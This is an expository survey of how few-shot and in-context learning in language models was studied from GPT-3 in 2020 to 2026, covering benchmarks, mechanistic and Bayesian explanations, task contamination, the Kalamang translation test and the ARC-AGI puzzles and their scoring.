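OpenAI's language model GPT-3 changed what most people in the field meant by few-shot learning. It had 175 billion weights and was trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a particular task well usually meant fine-tuning it, which is further training on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put a few examples in the prompt.

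They used three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100. One of their tasks was to remove stray symbols from a word. A short few-shot prompt for it might look like this:

```
c!a.r p/e t = carpet
w.i/n!d o.w = window
g/a!r.d e.n =
```

GPT-3 continues the text. If it has picked up the pattern, the most probable continuation is "garden". Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning because the model can learn the task only from the text it is given.

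The table shows how its accuracy changed with the number of examples.

| Task | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been cycled round | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
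| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

Examples helped most with the word puzzles, which GPT-3 could hardly do from instructions alone. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that it was learning them from the prompt, since such artificial puzzles were unlikely to be in its training data, though they couldn't be certain. With trivia, examples can't supply the answers, so the small improvement probably came from showing the model what kind of answer to give. Examples probably helped in the same way on LAMBADA, where a passage can usually continue in many ways, by making it clear that the task called for exactly one word. A single example was not enough to do this and lowered the score.

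GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples was uneven. It failed the backwards-words task even with 100 examples, though a child who can spell could do it after one. Part of the reason may be that GPT-3 processes text in chunks averaging about 0.7 of a word, not letter by letter. It also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

### Larger models and more examples

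Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million weights. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores rose with size for all three kinds of prompt, and few-shot scores rose fastest. The researchers warned that this average was not a rigorous measure, but the pattern suggested that larger models made better use of examples. Small models sometimes couldn't use them at all. On LAMBADA, the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, which was over 100 times smaller than GPT-3, mostly couldn't do tasks from few or no examples.

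More examples usually helped too. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to outscore BERT-Large, a model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. With 32 per task, it scored 71.8, against BERT-Large's 69.0. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, so fine-tuning still gave much better results with enough data.

Arithmetic showed the effect of size most clearly. The figures below are for few-shot prompts, and GPT-3 had to get every digit right.

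| Problem | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 94.2% |
| Adding or subtracting four-digit numbers | 25–26% |
| Adding or subtracting five-digit numbers | 9–10% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 29.2% |

The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, got only about half of the two-digit sums right and less than 10% of everything else.

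To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for the test's 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions. They found 17 of the additions and two of the subtractions. The search covered only a couple of ways of writing a sum, but memorised answers to those exact questions can't explain much of an 80% score. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which looks more like a failed calculation than failed recall. But someone who has learned how to add can add five-digit numbers with a little more care. GPT-3's accuracy fell so steeply on longer numbers that it can't have been applying the general method reliably.

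The test with made-up words attracted attention because young children learn words in a similar way. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 one example, consisting of a made-up word, its definition and a sentence using it. They then gave it five more made-up words with definitions and asked for a sentence using each. One definition said that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3's sentence began "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". GPT-3 had made up a past tense, though "at each other" is a little awkward. Another definition said that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 wrote about loving to play one at home.

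All five sentences were at least plausible, and Brown and colleagues had not discarded any bad attempts. But five unscored sentences are weak evidence. Each definition also made it obvious whether the new word was a noun or a verb, and very little about "Gigamuru" except its spelling was new to a model trained on millions of sentences about musical instruments.

### How few-shot learning changed its meaning

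Before GPT-3, engineers had to build quick learning into a system. BPL had a model of pen strokes. Matching networks, like GPT-3, kept their weights fixed when given new categories, but their designers had built in a procedure for comparing examples and trained them on thousands of problems in the same format as the test. MAML trained again on every new problem. GPT-3 had no component or training exercises designed for learning from examples. It was trained to predict text, and it gained the ability to follow a pattern set by examples from that training. Unlike the earlier systems, it could also switch from arithmetic to translation when given a different prompt, without any change to its weights.

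This breadth, which the Omniglot systems had lacked, made few-shot learning a much more convincing sign of generality. But GPT-3 needed far more data than people do, and learning from little data was what had made human learning impressive in the first place. "Few-shot" now referred only to the number of examples in the prompt. The model had already trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop about 1,600 years to read.

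It also became harder to tell whether a task was new to the learner. The Omniglot tests kept whole alphabets out of the training data, but nobody could check all of GPT-3's training text. Brown and colleagues said that their term "in-context learning" left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training, and other researchers soon designed experiments to find out.

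### The claim that AGI had arrived

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had achieved the most important parts of AGI.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig begin by distinguishing narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system does one task, or a fixed set of tasks, that its engineers chose and trained it for. Adding more tasks doesn't make it general, because it still does only what the engineers had in mind. They argued that the new models were general because they could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages, and could work with images and sound as well as text. The models could also take instructions for tasks their designers had never thought of. One example is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up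 term for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". They considered in-context learning especially important because it extended a model's range from the tasks in its training data to anything a person could describe.

They admitted that the models invented citations, repeated biases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but they compared them to ENIAC, the computer completed in 1945. Although ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because, unlike earlier machines, it could be programmed to do almost any calculation. They thought people would similarly look back on these models as the first examples of AGI.

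Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also replied to critics who said that a neural network trained on text could never be intelligent, whatever it did. They argued that if a system passes a well-constructed test, nobody should reject it because of how it was built, and that anyone who thinks the test is too easy should improve the test. They thought some existing tests were inadequate. Passing a law exam doesn't qualify a model to be a lawyer, they noted, because developers often tune models to the exact kinds of question on the exam.

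The essay is right that a system can be general without being very good at anything. But this means the essay used "AGI" for something less than matching people across most cognitive tasks. It claimed that the models could perform "competently" at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as the task can be put into words and scored.

The comparison with ENIAC also does not show that a language model can learn any task someone describes, which is a question for experiments. ENIAC was general by design, since a machine that can repeat steps and choose between them according to earlier results can carry out any calculation that fits in its memory. The essay points out that neural networks can in principle be built to compute anything a computer can, but a particular trained model may not be able to. If the models were mostly recognising tasks similar to those in their training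 data, in-context learning would extend their range much less than the essay supposed.

Critics responded quickly. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) compared the claim to Minsky's reputed belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. The hosts of the podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) called the essay "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a grading scheme from Google DeepMind, cited the essay's claim as the boldest of several views, alongside the milder claim that language models showed "sparks" of AGI.

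Agüera y Arcas had not changed his mind by September 2026, when he told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it can do many other things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagreed for much the same reason that had led Lake's group to study one-shot learning. He thinks a truly intelligent machine would have read far less than a person has and would learn much better.

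## What few-shot prompting turned out to measure, 2021–2026

GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, but Brown and colleagues had left open whether it learned the tasks from those examples or recognised them from its training. The difference matters because a system that only recognises tasks can do only those its training covered.

### Picking out a task from training

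*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model could follow examples without learning anything new. A model predicts text better if it can infer what kind of document it is reading. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt gives Einstein's nationality and then Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was", a model that knows this pattern will continue with "Polish". The examples show which pattern applies, but the model learned both the pattern and Curie's nationality in training.

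Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

A few examples can be enough to establish which concept applies. Suppose a model starts with a 10% probability that the task is to give nationalities, and each example is ten times as likely if that is the task as if it isn't. One example raises the probability to 53%, two to 92%, and three to 99%.

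Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples such a model makes the best possible predictions, provided that the right concept is distinct enough from the others. This holds even though prompts differ from ordinary text, which rarely jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". But the proof assumes that the task is among the concepts in the training text, so it doesn't cover new tasks. They also trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts, and these networks did learn from examples. Some did better with no examples than with a few, as GPT-3 had when a single example lowered its score on LAMBADA. These results show that recognition could produce few-shot learning, but not that GPT-3 was doing nothing else.

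### Learning procedures inside the network

Other researchers looked for a learning procedure in the network itself. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network whose attention heads pick out which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that work together to continue a pattern:

1. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it.
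2. The second, called the induction head, searches for an earlier token that came straight after a copy of the current one.
3. It then makes that earlier token more probable as the next output.

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, the induction head raises the probability of "sat". The same procedure works on random sequences of tokens, which the model can't be recalling from training. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads also match similar tokens, which would let a model continue a pattern of examples instead of only copying.

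Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, just when the models become much better at using earlier text. When they changed a network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence was only correlational. The study measured this ability by how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th, which covers more than learning a task from examples.

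Later work added more direct evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial sequences, disabling all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights to guessing. A model with 3 billion weights also did far worse, but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that the training time a simplified transformer needs to form an induction head grows with the square of the length of the text.

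Researchers have also trained transformers only on regression problems. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers that follow a hidden rule, such as (1, 3) and (2, 6), and then a new number, such as 4. Here the rule is $y = 3x$, so the answer is 12. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), the predictions of such networks closely match those of models trained by the usual method, gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the error. This shows that a transformer can carry out a learning procedure without changing its weights. But these networks had been trained on many regression problems, much as matching networks had been trained on image problems, so a model trained on ordinary text may not do the same.

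### Examples with the wrong labels

The two accounts predict different results when the examples have wrong answers. A model should do worse if it learns from the examples, but should hardly be affected if it only needs to recognise the task.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the labels in few-shot examples need to be correct. They used six language models, including GPT-3, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They gave the models 16 examples with either correct labels or labels picked at random. In a sentiment task, a favourable film review might be labelled "negative". Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

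Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the model GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement that correct examples gave it. In classification, wrong labels lowered its performance by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no examples. Other changes mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So the examples helped mainly by showing what the questions looked like and which answers were possible.

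*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, found that a model's size affected how it used the examples in its prompt. The researchers reversed every label in the examples but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the reversed labels perfectly would have given it a score of 9.7%, so it was mostly following them.

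The researchers also replaced the labels with the unrelated words "foo" and "bar". Small models then did much worse, and large ones only slightly worse. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored at about chance with 8 billion or 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion.

These results show that large models do use the labels. But when there are only two labels, the examples only have to show which label goes with which class. A model could recognise the sentiment task from training and rename the answers. In a better test of learning from the same paper, the largest models sorted lists of numbers into two classes by a rule they could get only from the examples.

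Training also continued to influence the models' answers. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse at learning reversed labels than ordinary ones. A system that relied on the examples alone would do equally well on both.

A model that follows reversed labels may still be weighing up concepts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that a Bayesian learner would also follow them once the examples outweighed its earlier expectations. Other evidence counts against a strictly Bayesian account. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average as it adds its own predictions to the prompt. *AutoElicit* cites experiments in which language models' predictions did drift. A Bayesian account, which describes the answer a model should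 reach, may also be compatible with an account of how the network reaches it.

### Tasks that the models had already practised

If a model's training data contain worked examples of a task, a few-shot test no longer measures how well the model learns the task from the few examples in the prompt. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) describes this problem. Task contamination can occur even when the test's own questions haven't leaked, because any worked examples of the task can cause it.

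"Task Contamination: Language Models May Not Be Few-Shot Anymore" (2023) tested 12 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on 16 classification tasks, and compared the date of each dataset with the date of each model's training data. Models were far more likely to beat a simple baseline, always giving the most common label, on datasets older than their training data. Models fine-tuned on each task did about equally well on old and new datasets, so the newer ones weren't harder in general.

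Li and Flanigan then asked the models to produce training examples for each task, and treated success as a sign of contamination. Fifty-one combinations of a model and a newer dataset showed no such sign, and the model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

This is strong evidence that early few-shot scores overstated how well models learned new tasks, but 1 in 51 probably makes the models look worse than they were. Most of the 51 involved weaker models. The five combinations that Li and Flanigan set aside as possibly contaminated all involved later GPT-3 series models, which were among the strongest they tested. A capable model might make up an example of a task it has never seen from the description in the prompt.

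### Familiar tasks with the rules changed

Researchers can also take a task that models do well and change one of its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, including addition. In base 9, people would carry a 1 when a column reaches nine, instead of ten as in the usual base 10, so 27 + 35 makes 63 instead of 62. Someone who understands carrying needs only to change when they do it.

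GPT-4 got 100% of two-digit additions right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9, which rose to 38.6% when the prompt told it to think step by step. It could usually give the next number in base 9, so it hadn't simply missed the instruction. It did better in base 8 (82.3%) and base 16 (63.0%), which are common in computing, than in base 9 or base 11 (38.4%). This suggests its skill depended partly on how often each base appeared in its training data.

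The other tasks showed the same pattern. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was 87.8% accurate at judging whether a chess opening was legal. When Wu and colleagues swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it could identify the pieces' new positions. But on most tasks, models did better than chance under the new rules, so they weren't relying on recall alone.

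The main tests contained only instructions, but Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 worked examples of two-digit addition.

| Examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% |

In base 8, GPT-4 needed little more than one example, which suggests that it recognized a method it already had. In base 9, its accuracy rose gradually, as if it were learning from the examples. Few-shot prompting seems to have involved both recognition and learning, in proportions that depended on how familiar the task was. Wu and colleagues didn't test people on the same problems, but they suspected that people would also make more mistakes in an unfamiliar base if they had to hurry, though not if they had enough time.

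### Learning a language from one book

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a test that requires a model to learn much more than a changed rule. The model has to translate between English and Kalamang. Ruder notes in *True Zero Shot MT* that fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang and that it is essentially absent from training data. The model gets a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of sentences in the two languages. This came closer than any earlier few-shot test to requiring a machine to learn a new subject as a person might, and a human learner provided a baseline.

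Google used the test to evaluate Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, criticised parts of both the original evaluation and Google's. The original test had only 50 short, easy sentences to translate in each direction, and the human learner could pick up some of the language from the test itself. In Google's evaluation, the same learner, who was not fluent, rated both the model's translations and their own.

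Aycock and colleagues also asked which parts of the book helped. They separated its translated examples from its explanations of grammar and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of the model. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their characters and words matched those of correct translations.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
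|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Five translated sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations made up about four fifths of the book but added almost nothing. Translations into Kalamang scored only 0.7 points higher with the whole book than with the annotated sentences, and translations into English scored 0.3 points lower with the whole book than with the translated examples. Neither difference was significant. Five translated sentences worked better than the whole book for translation into Kalamang, and the word list alone accounted for much of the improvement over an empty prompt. Aycock and colleagues also trained a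 small translation model on the book's sentences, and it came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book.

Gemini could hardly translate Kalamang without the materials, so it did learn something new from them, which is a problem for the view that models only recognise tasks from training. But it learned mostly by matching words and sentences. There was little sign that it could read a rule and apply it, the ability that had made the test impressive as a measure of general learning. Linguists had written the book to describe Kalamang rather than to teach it, so a textbook might have worked better. Aycock and colleagues also tested only one long-context model, and a stronger one might make better use of the explanations.

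### How few-shot learning became ordinary

While researchers were still arguing about what the examples did, models stopped needing them for most tasks. Developers had begun instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Users could then ask for a summary or a translation without showing the model an example.

The Google experiments suggest that instruction tuning made models better at using examples but less likely to follow examples that contradicted what they had already learned. The tuned version of the smallest PaLM model did 9.6 percentage points better than the original when the labels were "foo" and "bar". But when the labels were reversed, none of the tuned PaLM models scored below chance, while an untuned one fell to 31% by following the reversed labels.

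Few-shot scores then stopped separating the best systems. GPT-3 had needed examples to get every two-digit addition right. By 2023, the four models Wu and colleagues tested, from three companies, all scored between 98.7% and 100% on such sums with only an instruction. Examples were still useful for showing a model what format a user wanted, but following a format is weak evidence of general intelligence.

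Researchers dropped few-shot learning as a test partly because machines had succeeded at it. The experiments with labels, dates and changed rules had also shown that a model could succeed without learning much from the examples.

### The demand for learning that lasts

Whatever a model learns from a prompt disappears when the conversation ends, because its weights haven't changed. A person starting a job keeps what they learn on the first day and builds on it for years. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning this way without forgetting earlier skills.

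The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made continual learning central to the debate about AGI in June 2025, when his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) called its absence "a huge bottleneck". By his own estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to help produce his podcast, and he concluded that it was hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models. He thought this, rather than timid management, explained why large companies weren't using the models to transform how they worked.

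Leading AI developers disagreed about how hard continual learning was. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August that there was some evidence it was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was also less sceptical than Patel. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he observes that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the problem stays solved. A company could likewise improve the instructions for a task once and give them to every copy of the model. But then the people who write the instructions are doing the learning, and Patel's complaint was that the model can't learn for itself.

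In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected diminishing returns even for a model that could learn on the job. If a thousand copies of a model work as consultants, each may learn a lot, but the next thousand will mostly meet problems that others have already solved.

One way to make learning last is to update a model's weights based on what it reads. *SIEVE* (2026) does this on the Kalamang test, using about 50,000 tokens from the grammar book along with the paired sentences. Another way is to let the model keep notes and reread them. This leaves its weights unchanged, but the notes are useful only if the model can learn well from text in its prompt.

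### Tests of learning from supplied text

By 2026 researchers were testing models' ability to learn from a prompt with harder material than a list of examples. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, each containing necessary information that a model is unlikely to have met in training. *From Context to Skills* (2026) lists four kinds of task: reasoning with specialist knowledge, applying a system of rules, following a procedure, and drawing conclusions from data or simulations. The best model in the original CL-bench study, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks.

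This is a very low score for an ability people credited to GPT-3 in 2020, though the marking is detailed. The benchmark has 31,607 marking criteria, or almost 17 per task. If missing a single criterion meant failing the task, a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would solve only about 25% of tasks. GPT-5.1 also marked the answers, including its own, though it agreed with human markers more than 90% of the time. The result dates from February 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

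A total score can't show why a model failed, so *CLBench-V* (July 2026), which uses images as well as text, has separate tasks for finding information in the material, applying it, and learning something new from it. A model may miss the relevant passage or misuse it. It may also find the passage but still answer from what it learned in training, as the smaller models did when researchers reversed the example labels.

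## The ARC-AGI puzzles, 2019–2026

By 2023, success after a few examples no longer proved that a machine had learned quickly, because it might have practised the task in training. François Chollet, then at Google, had proposed avoiding this problem by using only tasks that neither the machine nor its developers had seen. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence in a way that explains why new tasks matter. With it, Chollet released a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which later became ARC-AGI-1.

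### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. In people the two go together, since a strong chess player must have learned the game. But a developer can give a machine the same skill by building in knowledge of the game or by supplying unlimited practice. On this view, no single skill can demonstrate intelligence.

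Simplified, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of} \left[ \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

The full version also weights each task by its importance and allows for different courses of training. Chollet measured the three quantities in the fraction by the lengths of computer programs:

- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond the practice examples. Suppose a programmer has the untrained system and the shortest program that gets every practice example right. The difficulty is the share of a working solution that the programmer would still have to write.
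- *Prior knowledge* is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts practising.
- *Experience* is the amount of relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during practice.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.4, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. One needs 0.2 of experience and scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1. The other needs 0.6 and scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. A third system starts with 0.8 of the solution built in and needs no practice. At most 0.2 of the solution is left for it to work out, so it scores at most 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, even though it looks like the fastest learner.

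No general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task, so the formula can help researchers design tests but not score them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use. He had not claimed that it covered everything in the everyday idea, and wrote that many other definitions might be valid.

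### How a puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in each pair. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to draw the whole output grid, choosing its size and getting every square right. Chollet allowed three attempts.

The made-up puzzle below is simpler than most of the real ones. R is a red square, B is a blue square, and each dot is an empty square.

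```
Example 1                     Example 2
. . . . .      . . . . .      . R .      . . .
R . . . B  ->  . . . R B      . . .  ->  . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . .      . R .
                              . B .      . B .
```

Test
B . . . . R R
. . . . . R R  ->  ?
```

In example 1, the red square moves three places to the right and stops beside the blue one. "Move red three places to the right" would explain this, but in example 2 the red square moves two places down. A rule that fits both is "move the red object towards the blue one until they touch". In the test, the red object is a block of four squares, and it has to move left, which neither example shows. The answer is:

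```
B R R . . . .
. R R . . . .
```

A program that could only move single squares right or down would get both examples right but fail the test. Chollet called this gap between the examples and the test "generalisation difficulty".

To keep prior knowledge equal, Chollet used only ideas that psychologists think people are born with or develop very early, including that objects persist and affect each other by touching, that agents have goals, and the basics of small numbers and geometry. He left out words and learned symbols such as arrows. He made most of the puzzles by hand, because a solver could work out the pattern behind puzzles that a single program had generated. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private.

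Chollet acknowledged weaknesses in ARC. His human baseline showed only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. The puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and nobody had shown that a good score predicted anything outside the test. He suggested that a machine with a human-level score could do a wide range of tasks that need human-like reasoning, but called his claims "highly speculative". Part of his evidence was that people's scores on similar tests predict their success elsewhere, which may not hold for machines.

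### Program search, test-time training and long reasoning

GPT-3 scored close to zero on the puzzles. For several years, the best systems relied instead on program search. For the puzzle above, a programmer would supply basic operations such as "find the red object" and "move it until it touches something". The computer would try combinations of operations until one reproduced every example, then run it on the test grid. This method won the first public contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

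In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% with the help of test-time training, in which a neural network trains briefly on the examples in a puzzle, often with rotated or recoloured copies, before it answers. Like MAML, test-time training changes the network's weights for each new problem.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. It was a reasoning model, which generates a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so it could propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. ARC Prize (2025) claimed its benchmark was the only one to pinpoint the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". The improvement was real, but that description is too strong, because GPT-4 had already shown some learning from examples when it added numbers in base 9.

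The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version kept the grids, but its puzzles combined several interacting rules and took people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. Language models could solve almost none of them. According to eWeek, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3% at the launch and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 0.0%.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
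| 2020 | Contest winner, program search | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | Best contest entry, test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, at two levels of computing | 75.7% and 87.5% | – |
| May 2025 | Best language model | – | about 3% |
| Late 2025 | Contest winner, test-time training | – | 24% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | over 90% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

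These scores come from different hidden sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Costs also varied widely. ARC Prize put the 2025 contest winner's cost at $0.20 per puzzle, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

A narrow program that could not hold a conversation could also solve some of the puzzles. In 2026, Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program-search system with no neural network, only operations for handling things such as objects and shapes. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. This was ten times Gemini 2.0 Flash's score at the launch, though the public puzzles may be easier to prepare for than the private ones.

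### Whether the puzzles were still new

Keeping test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles. The launch paper for the third version, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a method in which a model invents new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of practice puzzles, enough to cover most kinds of rule the private set might contain.

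The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not. Its evidence is a piece of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC data files represent colours by numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The foundation's prompt didn't include this code or the name of the test, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning.

This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC material, but weak evidence about how much the training helped, because thousands of web pages discuss the public puzzles and any large model's training data will include some of them. Still, the possibility that it helped weakens the argument from a high score. In Chollet's formula, practice on similar puzzles increases prior knowledge and reduces generalisation difficulty, even if nobody has seen the test puzzles before. The same 90% then indicates less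 intelligence, and an outsider who doesn't know what the model was trained on can't tell how much less.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a square. There are no instructions explaining what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

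The designers tried harder this time to keep the test unfamiliar. They published only 25 games and made the other 110 harder, with mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. They also rejected levels that random key presses would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score measures how many actions a player needs, which is a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense. For each level,

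$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions a typical person needed}}{\text{actions the machine needed}}\right)^2$$

A machine that takes twice as many actions as a person on a level scores 25% for it. Testers stop the machine at five times as many, where it would score 4%. A machine that is faster than a person can earn a small bonus, which offsets slower levels but can't make up for unfinished ones. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last 5, out of a total of 15. If a machine matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and then gets stuck, it scores (1 × 100% + 2 × 25%) ÷ 15 = 10%.

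The human figures come from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The "typical person" in the formula is the median of only those who completed the level.

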